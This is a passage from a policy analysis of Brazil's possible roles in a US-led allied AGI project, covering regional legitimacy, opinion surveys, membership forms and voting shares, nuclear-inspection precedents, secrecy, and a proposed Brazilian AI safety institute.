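The other is a pact against transnational crime, which Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador and Peru signed in Santiago in May 2026. According to MercoPress' *Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador, and Peru sign joint agreement* (2026), Kast's government convened the meeting, and the signatories planned to take the pact to the Organization of American States (OAS) and extend it to the rest of the continent. Brazil borders three of the five and has some of the region's most powerful criminal gangs. Brazil may have been absent more because of politics than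 weakness, since conservative governments were organizing among themselves, but the signatories still felt able to start without it.

### When the neighbors did follow

Malamud's cases are real, but they come from a period when Brazil was seeking higher international status. Its record with its neighbors looks better when it offered them something.

Ecuador and Peru fought a short border war in 1995. Brazil, Argentina, Chile and the United States were guarantors of an older treaty between the two, and Brazil did most of the coordinating. The presidents of Ecuador and Peru signed the final settlement in Brasília in October 1998, and it has held. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for an allied coalition, because Brazil and the United States worked side by side and both countries accepted them.

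UNASUR, which Brazil did most to create, brought in all twelve South American states in 2008. It helped calm a political crisis in Bolivia that year, although Chile, not Brazil, called the emergency summit. Ten years later, half of its members, including Brazil, had suspended their participation.

In 2022 Ilan Goldfajn, a Brazilian economist, won the presidency of the Inter-American Development Bank with about 80 percent of the votes, after Argentina withdrew its candidate. Brazil had sought the post in 2005 and lost. Goldfajn had been a central banker and a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, and governments of left and right could accept him, so his win partly reflected his own standing rather than Brazil's.

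In 2003, Brazil organized a group of developing countries at the World Trade Organization to oppose American and European farm subsidies, and a dozen or so Latin American governments joined. Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Peru left soon afterwards under pressure from Washington, which was offering several of them trade agreements. Costa Rica and El Salvador are now in Pax Silica. The episode suggests that Latin American governments will support Brazil against the United States only until Washington offers them something in return for leaving.

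Brazil's most recent attempt to bring the region together had a mixed result. Lula invited every South American president to Brasília in May 2023, and all but Peru's came. But after Lula described criticism of Maduro's government as a "narrative", Chile's Gabriel Boric, a fellow leftist, and Uruguay's Luis Lacalle Pou, from the right, both publicly contradicted him.

These cases suggest that Brazil's neighbors accept it more readily as a convener or mediator than as a country ranked above them, which is what a founding seat in an AGI coalition would make it. Argentina would have about as much reason to resent that seat as it had to resent the prospect of a Brazilian veto on the Security Council, and under Forethought's plan it could buy shares and have its own representative. Brazil would do better to offer its neighbors something, such as shared computing power or a promise to take their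 complaints to the board.

### The minerals study

Brazil tried to offer something of this kind in 2026 with its minerals study covering Chile and the Mercosur countries. According to Queiroz, the mines ministry and the development bank CAF want consultants to map the participants' deposits and production, estimate world demand for strategic minerals up to 2050, look for ways to cooperate on technology and regulation, and draw up a first list of joint projects. The idea came from a Mercosur working group in which Brazil took the lead.

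The neighbors had good reasons to be interested. Each would like to process ore at home instead of exporting it, and each is small compared with China, so together they might get better terms.

The United States moved faster than Brazil. Argentina signed a minerals framework with the United States on 4 February 2026, effective the same day. Chile followed its March declaration with a memorandum in April. Colombia's new government reached its own understandings with the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in September, the same month Queiroz described the Brazilian plan. Peru's agreement dates from 2024, under President Biden, so ideology does not explain all of this. Brazil offered a study, while the American tools Queiroz lists included finance and purchase contracts.

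The consultants are still at work, so it is too early to call the plan a failure. Chile can both belong to a regional supply chain and have an agreement with Washington, and Brazil's larger economy might yet attract processing plants that serve its neighbors. But so far the plan gives no reason to think that Argentina or Chile would change its AI policy because Brazil had changed its own.

### Publics

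Governments' signatures say little about what their citizens believe, and pollsters have rarely asked Latin Americans what they think of Brazil as a leader. The questions they have asked are only loosely related to AI:

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmericasBarometer, 2012 | about 41,000 people in 26 countries of the Americas | which country on a list, including Brazil, has the most influence in the region | far more chose the United States than Brazil |
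| GlobeScan for the BBC, 2014 | about 24,500 people in 24 countries worldwide | whether each country's influence in the world is "mainly positive" or "mainly negative" | 45% said positive for Brazil, 42% each for the United States and China |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | about 1,000 people or more in each of 25 countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico | how far people trust their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively | in the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China |

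The first two are old, and Brazil has since been through a deep recession, the impeachment of a president and an attempted coup. GlobeScan's figure is also a worldwide average. They suggest that people liked Brazil about as much as the great powers but thought it much less important. That popularity might help a coalition a little, if it has lasted.

Pew's question is closer to the subject. In the median country, most people did not trust the United States to regulate AI, and even fewer trusted China. Opinion of the United States can also change quickly. Pew found that the share of Mexicans with a favorable view of the country fell from 61 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025, after Trump returned to office. A project led by Washington would start at a disadvantage with such publics, so a respected regional member could in principle help. But Pew did not ask Argentines or Mexicans whether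 they trusted Brazil on AI. Of those Pew asked about, the most trusted was the European Union, which already belongs to Pax Silica.

Experiments could be more informative than polls because they show whether a fact about an organization changes what people think of it. Researchers describe an organization to a large sample, vary one detail at random, and compare the answers. In a 2019 study in four countries in different parts of the world, the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg varied how an international organization made its decisions and how well it performed. Both affected people's confidence in it, which lends some support to giving outsiders a say in decisions as well as a share of the benefits.

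Dellmuth and Tallberg ran another set of experiments in Britain, Germany and the United States, varying what people heard about an organization and who said it. Criticism moved opinion more reliably than praise, and governments and campaign groups were more persuasive than the organization itself. If this carries over to Latin America, Brazil's endorsement would help the coalition less than its denunciation would hurt, and attacks by Brazil's opposition on the decision to join could cancel out much of the benefit.

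One experiment did include a Latin American country. Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between different designs for a reformed United Nations. Respondents were generally open to giving the UN more authority. This is encouraging for global institutions, but it may not apply to an allied AGI project, which would not be open to every state as the UN is.

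Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Verhaegen surveyed elites and ordinary citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. In four of the five countries, elites had more confidence in international organizations than the public did. The officials and experts who would negotiate Brazil's membership might therefore overestimate how much other people care about it.

None of these studies varied whether Brazil, or any other particular country, was a member. A pollster could easily test this by describing the same AGI project to everyone in a sample of Argentines or Mexicans and telling a random half that Brazil had joined. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,600 people in each half, so five countries would need some 16,000 interviews. A third group could be told that Brazil had joined after American pressure. The survey would cost a tiny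 fraction of a project budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would be better evidence than any argument from Brazil's size.

### Latam-GPT and the region's AI researchers

Researchers and engineers are a smaller audience, but a coalition would want their help, and journalists and ministers ask for their opinions. They also have their own regional project, so it is possible to see who leads.

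Latam-GPT is an open language model built with text from Latin America to cover the region better than models trained mostly on English. CENIA, Chile's national AI center, coordinated the project and released the model in February 2026, with help from universities, libraries and public bodies in many countries. CENIA put the budget at about $550,000, most of it from CAF and CENIA's own funds. Brazil's AI plan sets aside about 350 times as much for models in Portuguese.

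Chile led Latam-GPT, though it has less than a tenth of Brazil's population and a tiny fraction of the money. Brazil contributed the most text of any country. CENIA, Chile's national AI center, reported in 2025 that about 685,000 of the project's roughly 2.6 million documents came from Brazil, followed by Mexico with about 385,000.

Other evidence also points to shared leadership at best. The Latin American AI Index, which CENIA compiles with the UN's regional economic commission, ranked Chile first and Brazil second in both 2024 and 2025. CENIA is a Chilean center, so its ranking of Chile first calls for a little caution, but few people in the field would put Brazil far ahead. Brazil publishes more AI research than any other country in the region, but the main regional gathering for AI researchers, Khipu, has met in Montevideo and Santiago.

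Language explains part of this. Brazil's model-builders work mainly on Portuguese, which is useful to hardly anyone else in South America. There is nothing wrong with a government spending its research money on its own language, but this doesn't win Brazil a following among Spanish speakers.

A coalition that wanted credibility with these researchers could approach Chile's CENIA as easily as the Brazilian government, and Chile is already in Pax Silica. Brazil's advantage would be scale. If its membership brought a regional research center, or time on large computers for students from Lima and Bogotá, the researchers would probably notice. But they might dislike a project that kept its model weights secret, since Latam-GPT's builders made a point of publishing theirs, and Brazil's membership would not remove that objection.

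### What joining could cost Brazil

Some of Brazil's reputation comes from keeping its distance from Washington, and Brazil might lose that part by joining. Supporters of admission tend to assume that its reputation would stay the same and that the project could benefit from all of it.

Brazil's support for a US intervention in 1965 offers a rough test of how much legitimacy it could lend in the region. In April of that year, US troops landed in the Dominican Republic during a civil war. The United States then asked the OAS to turn the occupation into an inter-American force, and got 14 votes, the minimum required. Brazil sent about 1,100 soldiers, the largest Latin American contingent, and a Brazilian general took command. Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had voted against the force, and the Brazilian commander did not win them over.

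In 2004 Brazil again supplied the commander and the largest contingent for a force in the Caribbean, this time a UN force in Haiti. American marines had again arrived first, but Chile, Ecuador, Peru and Uruguay, four of the five countries that had opposed the 1965 force, now sent troops, as did Argentina.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of American leadership, because other things also changed between the two missions. Brazil was a military dictatorship in 1965 and a democracy in 2004, the Cold War had ended, and the UN mandate probably mattered a good deal as well. Still, the comparison suggests that Brazil's participation helps when its neighbors already see a mission as legitimate on other grounds, and does little to legitimize one they regard as Washington's.

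In Brazil, joining the coalition would do political damage mostly on the left. In a Quaest poll of about 2,000 Brazilians in July 2025, days after Trump's tariff letter, 72 percent said Trump was wrong to impose tariffs on the grounds that Brazil was persecuting Bolsonaro. On election night in October 2026, Lula said he had defeated foreign interference through digital platforms, according to Xinhua. He would have to explain to his supporters why he was then putting the country's access to AI under a board on which the United States held most of the votes.

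A right-wing president would have less trouble with supporters but would add less to the coalition's legitimacy in the region. Few people in Mexico City or Montevideo would be surprised if a Bolsonaro government signed an agreement with Washington, and few would change their minds because of it. Brazil's signature would be most persuasive from a president known to be reluctant, who would sign only if the terms were good.

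The damage could still be smaller than Brazilian diplomats fear. India joined Pax Silica and chaired BRICS in the same year. El Salvador signed in June, and less than two weeks later its UN ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired the first UN dialogue on AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Evidently a government can join an American supply-chain group and keep its place in forums open to everyone. But an AGI monopoly would be far more divisive than a declaration about supply chains, especially if it cut some developing countries off from AI trade. Brazil would then have to defend the decision to the countries it claims to speak for.

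### The likely size of the gain

Brazil would strengthen a coalition's legitimacy in Latin America most clearly by the share of the region's people its members govern. The six Latin American governments in Pax Silica represent about 13 percent of the population of Latin America and the Caribbean. If the same six joined an AGI project, adding Brazil would raise that share to about 45 percent, a larger increase than any other country in the region could provide. This increase would not depend on Brazil's neighbors following its lead.

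Brazil's membership seems likely to add only a little legitimacy elsewhere in Latin America. At present, its signature might sway Uruguay and perhaps one or two other governments. The signature could also make the agreement more durable when right-wing governments lose power, which would help a project that had to last for decades. No one has measured Brazil's effect on public opinion elsewhere in the region, but a reasonable guess is a few percentage points in either direction. Researchers would respond mainly to the computing power and jobs that came with membership.

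Those estimates assume that Brazil joined freely and on terms it had helped to set. If it joined under the threat of tariffs, the 1965 case is the better guide, and the gain outside Brazil could easily be zero or negative. A coalition could increase the gain by letting Brazil win concessions for other countries, such as the advance notice of suspensions that Amigo wants for Chile. Chile could not get that clause in June, so Chileans would have a reason to welcome Brazil's membership if Brazil obtained it for every member.

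## Possible forms of membership and the rules Brazil would have to accept

Several positions lie between founding an AGI project and being shut out of AI trade. Brazil could, for example, ask for advance notice of suspensions without holding a founder's seat. It is already a partial member of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where in March 2024 it became the first associate member from the Americas. Associates pay a reduced subscription. Their companies can bid for contracts and their citizens can apply for some jobs, but their governments have no vote on CERN's council.

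### Four forms compared

Forethought's plan provides for founders, later members that buy shares, and countries in good standing. It has no adviser role, so the adviser terms below are a guess based on how other organizations treat observers.

| Form | What Brazil would get | What it would give up | What it could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | votes, a kill switch, a fragment of the weights, a chance to host data centers | large training runs without approval, a big investment, probably most of its AI work with China | the treaty itself, then every major decision |
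| Later member | votes and profits in proportion to its purchase, the right to buy frontier chips | large training runs without approval, the purchase price | major decisions on which the founders split |
| Adviser on safety and benefits | early sight of some safety tests, a hearing before important votes | some staff time, a promise of confidentiality | arguments and wording, but no votes |
| Country in good standing | a small free share, restricted access to models, AI trade | large training runs without permission | nothing formal |

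An adviser would still need good standing, because otherwise the coalition would be taking its advice while refusing to trade with it. The role is therefore best seen as an addition for an outsider that already follows the rules.

The draft treaty attached to Forethought's note puts half of the project's computing in the United States and the other half on the territory of other founders, so a later member would host none of it. Brazil's clean electricity, probably its best physical asset, would therefore be useful to the project only if Brazil were a founder, which is also the role that raises the most worries about secrecy. The coalition could soften this rule by letting later members host older models, whose theft would do less damage.

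### When Brazil's vote would count

The founders hold 67 percent of the equity (52 for the United States and 15 for the other eight together), only a third of a point more than major decisions require. If they all agreed, they could pass anything without other members' votes.

Suppose the eight smaller founders held equal shares of 1.875 points each, and the two-thirds rule applied to all equity, including shares that carry no vote. The founders who still agreed would then need outside votes as follows:

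| Smaller founders voting no | Votes of the rest | Points needed from later members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% | none |
| 1 | 65.1% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 63.3% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 59.5% | the decision fails, because fewer than two thirds of founders agree |

If the United States voted no, nothing would pass.

A later member with two points could by itself replace the votes of one dissenting founder. Company shares carry no vote, so the other founders would need Brazil's vote more if companies bought more of the shares on offer. If governments bought the whole 23 percent, Washington could look for its missing 1.5 points among dozens of them. If companies bought 19 points and governments only four, Brazil's two points would be half of the outside votes.

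The founders' shares would probably be unequal, since Japan and Germany can invest far more than New Zealand. If the founders divided the 15 points by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2, and the other founders could outvote it on their own. Germany would get about 3.6, so without its vote the other founders would need a little over three points from other members.

All of this changes if the project counts only voting shares, a point Forethought leaves open. The 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing would presumably carry no votes while its holders remained outsiders. If companies then bought 12 of the 23 points on sale, only 78 points would carry votes, and the United States would hold two thirds of them by itself. The only remaining check on Washington would be the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree. Forethought's summary includes that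 requirement, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. This looks like a slip, but Brazil's lawyers should raise it before the finance ministry discusses the price.

### What a seat would cost

Only countries that contribute more than one percent of the investment would have a seat on the project's board. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, a board seat would cost Brazil more than $10 billion, or about half a percent of a year's national income. Brazil's AI plan spends about $800 million a year, including loans to companies, so the seat would cost as much as twelve years of the plan. Grants and ordinary budget money come to only about $300 million a year, which would take more than thirty years to pay for the seat. The two percentage points that could replace a founder would cost $20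 billion.

The first stage of the project would be cheaper. One percent of a $100 billion project is $1 billion, but Brazil would have to keep buying as the project grew or lose its seat.

If Brazil bought shares in proportion to its income, it might fall just short of a board seat. The nine founders produce a little under half of the world's income and Brazil about 2 percent. If every non-founding country bought shares in proportion to its income, Brazil would hold about 0.8 percent of the project, or about 1.2 percent if China stayed out.

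Bringing in Petrobras would not solve this. Its shares would carry no vote, and the draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion, several times what Petrobras is worth.

Brazil might do better to join through the Mercosur trade bloc. The draft invites "economic areas" as well as countries and names the European Union as one, so Mercosur could arguably buy a joint stake. By the same rough calculation, its members together would come to just over one percent. Argentina would struggle to win a seat alone, so it has a reason to share one, but Brazil and Argentina would have to agree on how to vote.

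A coalition should also ask Brazil for its financial contribution early. In 1997 Brazil joined the International Space Station by promising about $120 million worth of equipment. The costs rose, Brazil never delivered the equipment, and NASA eventually stopped counting on it. A Brazilian astronaut reached the station in 2006 on a Russian rocket, in a seat that Brazil paid for separately.

### The free share

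If Brazil were in good standing, it would pay nothing and hold about 0.17 percent, and its share would stay small under any plausible assumptions. The 0.17 percent figure assumes that all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualify, that the project hands out the whole 10 percent, and that the founders take none of it. If the founders also took a portion, Brazil's share would fall to about 0.16 percent. If China and Russia failed to qualify and the others divided their portion, it would rise to about 0.21 percent.

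Under the draft treaty, members receive everything that outsiders in good standing receive, so Brazil would keep its free share if it later bought more. But because the free share is not an investment, it probably would not count toward the one percent needed for the board.

The draft also includes a promise to give outsiders "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", but it doesn't specify who decides what is fair. If AGI suddenly made some resource very valuable, this share could be worth far more than the equity. Brazil would have a strong interest in settling what counts as fair, but as a country in good standing it would have no formal way to do so.

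### What latecomers got from Intelsat

Forethought borrowed much of its design from Intelsat, the satellite consortium, which Brazil joined in the mid-1960s after others had settled the terms. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the United States decided within a month of passing its 1962 satellite law to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks. It did so because it wanted votes weighted by use and expected them to ask for one vote per country. It also assumed that they would be easy to persuade afterwards.

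The first agreement, in 1964, gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes. Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17 percent. But the agreement was temporary, and its members had promised to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. It also created an assembly in which every country had one vote.

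Brazil did fairly well out of Intelsat. It opened its first large ground station in 1969, in time for Brazilians to watch the moon landing live. It later leased Intelsat capacity for calls and television within Brazil, and in 1985 it launched its own satellite. Intelsat's rules also barred it from charging poorer countries more than rich ones, so poorer countries benefited when competition in rich countries pushed prices down.

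The draft AGI treaty is temporary too. A permanent agreement would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. So Brazil could accept poor terms now and hope to improve them, as the latecomers to Intelsat did.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work a second time. Washington made concessions in 1973 partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. An AGI project might make the lead much larger, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade away its later influence. Intelsat also needed other countries to build ground stations and to vote for the radio frequencies it used. An AGI project would need very little from Brazil, which could use the models over an ordinary internet connection. Brazil could launch its own satellite when it outgrew Intelsat, but as a member of the AGI project it could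 not train a frontier model without approval.

Intelsat had one rule that Brazil should ask for. Governments with small holdings could combine to elect a board member, and a few regional groups of five or more governments could do so however small their combined share. A similar rule in the coalition would let poor countries take part without buying even a one percent share.

### Would Brazil accept inspections?

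Every form of membership involves checks on how Brazil uses its computers. Even a country in good standing must "verifiably" have stayed under the training limit. Brazil's nuclear record is the best guide to how its government would react to such checks.

Brazil and Argentina both ran secret nuclear programs under military rule. Brazil ended its weapons program in 1990 without building a bomb, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. The next year the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also inspects the plants under a four-party agreement dated December 1991 and in force since March 1994, according to its *Country Factsheets* (2026). Brazil had therefore been under inspection for years before it joined the Non-Proliferation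 Treaty in 1998.

ABACC shows that Brazil will open sensitive sites if it helps write the rules and a neighbor accepts the same burden. An AGI coalition would find this hard to copy because its inspectors would visit Brazil's computers, but Brazilians would not inspect a laboratory in California. A regional inspectorate might help, with Brazilians, Argentines and Chileans checking one another's large data centers and reporting to the coalition. Brazil already argues for something like this in the nuclear field. According to the Delegation of Brazil's *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), Brazil's ambassador said in May 2026 that anyone who wants stronger inspections should take existing arrangements into account.

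Brazil has declined to adopt the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA much more information and lets it visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 countries have one in force, including all nine of Forethought's proposed founders. Brazil's ambassador called such protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and linked the duties of countries without nuclear weapons to disarmament by those that have them. The 2024 assessment by Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project that grades countries' nuclear policies, gave Brazil 43 points out of 61 on non-proliferation and noted its reluctance about the protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which supports abolishing nuclear weapons and is not hostile to Brazil's view of disarmament, also urges it to conclude one.

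Brazil's refusal to sign an Additional Protocol has hurt it less than it might have. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology and wanted buyers to have an Additional Protocol. Brazil and Argentina were members of the group, which works by consensus, and the final text accepted a regional safeguards system like theirs as an alternative. Brazil could not have won that exception as an outsider. This may be the best argument from its own history for joining a small group.

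Brazil has also kept some secrets from inspectors. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende behind panels, saying it wanted to protect its technology. The IAEA settled for checking the uranium going in and out and seeing some of the surrounding pipes. Since 2022 Brazil has been negotiating special procedures for the fuel of its planned nuclear submarine, again to reassure inspectors without revealing the design. The talks were still going on in May 2026.

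*Australia and Brazil in the nuclear hierarchical order* (Guimarães, 2025) contrasts two countries that both want nuclear submarines but have treated the non-proliferation system differently. Australia was the first country to bring an Additional Protocol into force, and the United States and Britain will supply it with submarines that run on weapons-grade uranium. Brazil is building its own, which will use low-enriched fuel. Australia is one of the proposed founders of the coalition partly because of this sort of record.

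Inspectors could count chips and read electricity meters, much as they weigh uranium. But Forethought's plan also requires proof that an approved model cannot do much to automate AI research. Electricity readings can't establish that, so inspectors would have to examine the model itself, which is closer to looking behind the panels that hide the centrifuges at Resende.

Brazil would probably accept regular checks at sites it had declared and refuse surprise visits anywhere else. The coalition could accept these terms from Brazil, since a secret run above the limit would need something like forty of the country's planned supercomputers and would be hard to hide. The problem is that Russia or Saudi Arabia would ask for the same terms.

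### Would it keep American secrets?

The best evidence on secrecy comes from Alcântara, a Brazilian launch center near the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives rockets extra speed. Many satellites contain American parts, so hardly anyone can launch commercially from there without the US government's consent.

Brazil's Congress refused to approve the 2000 agreement after opponents objected to its restricted areas under American control and to a rule against spending the launch fees on developing rockets. The 2019 version kept the restricted areas but allowed Brazil to spend the fees on its space program, except on the large rockets covered by the missile-control regime. The Chamber of Deputies approved it by 329 votes to 86. Lula's party opposed the 2000 agreement, but his government has left the 2019 version in force since he returned to office in 2023.

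Brazil can accept foreign control over a fenced area on its own soil, and the arrangement can survive a change of president. But reaching the agreement took nineteen years and a president who admired Donald Trump. The rule on fees is also a warning for the AGI project, because Brazilians objected less to guarding American technology when the deal left them freer to build their own. An AGI treaty would require Brazil to guard the technology and give up building a rival, which is closer to the version of the agreement that failed.

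The deal's commercial benefits have been modest. South Korea's Innospace was the first foreign company to launch from Alcântara after the deal, with a small test rocket in 2023. A future Brazilian government will remember this if Washington again promises large commercial benefits in exchange for restrictions.

Rocket parts also leave after the launch, whereas a data center would hold model weights for years, and the most important secrets would be what its engineers know. The Alcântara agreement offers little help with that problem.

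### A safety institute as a first step

An AI safety institute would be a much smaller commitment than any of this. In 2025 the institute ITS Rio, working with the think tank CEBRI, proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" for Brazil. It would do research, publish guidance and connect Brazilian laboratories with similar institutes abroad. It would not regulate, and neither the government nor companies would control it.

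The design could give a coalition some evidence of Brazil's discretion before the coalition shares anything dangerous. If Brazil had an institute in the international network of safety institutes, its staff could take part in joint tests of models and get to know their counterparts. The network started in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten governments and blocs, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Six of the nine founding members in Forethought's proposal are among them, and the EU represents two more.

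The proposal was not written with AGI in mind, however. It raises the concern that the first institutes paid too much attention to existential threats, and it calls for one that also promotes the use of AI. Microsoft paid for part of the report. That doesn't make it wrong, but a company that sells AI has an interest in promoting its use. The proposed institute's independence from government could also be a drawback. Every institute in the first group answers to a government, and a coalition would hesitate to send confidential test results to a body that no state controls. Some of the officials and researchers consulted for the report in March 2025 also wanted a formal link to the state, and they mentioned Inmetro, the national standards agency, as a possible home.

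The government does not seem to have created such an institute. It is building smaller pieces of one in several places:

- Brazil's AI plan gives R$40 million (about $7 million) to a national center for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, all of it as research grants, according to a breakdown by the Brazilian government. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* classes the center under design and testing standards.
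- The data-protection agency is setting up its own AI center to examine systems within its remit, as reported by Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*.
- A bill from the Presidência da República (2026), the president's office, would allow federal bodies to support infrastructure for evaluating the safety of AI models. It permits this work but does not require or fund it.

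The R$40 million, spread over five years, comes to about $1.4 million a year. By CEBRI's figures, Singapore spends about $7.5 million a year on its institute and Britain more than $65 million. Brazil could match Singapore's spending for less than 0.1 percent of the price of a board seat.

Brazilians already do some of an adviser's work. André de Carvalho, a professor at the University of São Paulo, was one of 100 experts from 30 countries who worked on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, according to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025). LNCC's *Rio de Janeiro Hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Rio hosted the annual workshop of the Global Partnership on AI in May 2026. Guey and colleagues class both that partnership and the network of safety institutes as bodies that admit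 members by shared values. Brazil has already met that condition for the partnership, so it could probably meet it again.

### Which form for which view of Brazil

People who mainly fear an American dictatorship should want Brazil as a founder, because a government that seldom defers to Washington would then hold a kill switch. Founding membership would also add more legitimacy than any other form, at least among Brazilians and those who object to a project run entirely by rich countries. It would do the least for Argentina, which would see a rival promoted over it. However, Lula's position makes this form unlikely before 2031. PBS News' *Lula bucks regional shift to the right* (2026) describes his re-election as cementing Brazil's role as a counterweight to Washington, and that role would make Brazil an awkward partner in a shared laboratory.

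Good standing will be enough for someone who sees Brazil as a large market with useful ore and doubts that it will ever choose a side. The coalition could buy the minerals under ordinary contracts. By itself, this form would add almost no legitimacy to the coalition, because Brazil would get the same terms as every other compliant country and have no say in them.

Buying shares suits a Brazil that hedges but meets its financial commitments. As a later member, it would have access to few secrets and could seldom block decisions. Its purchase would show other developing countries that they could join too. But if the only members from the Global South were countries with $10 billion to spare, the project would not look very open to poorer countries such as Mozambique.

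An advisory role fits Brazil as Lula's diplomats describe it, a country that speaks for poorer countries and can talk to Beijing. Brazil would have to contribute little and could keep most of its distance from Washington. But the founders might seek its advice only for show, much as campaigners complained that the real decisions at AI summits were made elsewhere. If the project had to publish Brazil's advice and respond to it within, say, 60 days, outsiders could judge whether the founders were taking it seriously.

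A coalition need not choose one of these forms at the start. It could recognize Brazil's good standing, take it on as an adviser, and reserve two points of equity for it to buy at the founders' price until the end of 2031. That would give Lula's successor a year to decide, and the shares could go to someone else if Brazil declined. The treaty would need to state the tests for moving up, such as a working safety institute and a clean inspection record. Brazil has been negotiating to join the OECD since 2022 and still does not know when it will get in, so another open-ended promise is unlikely to persuade it.
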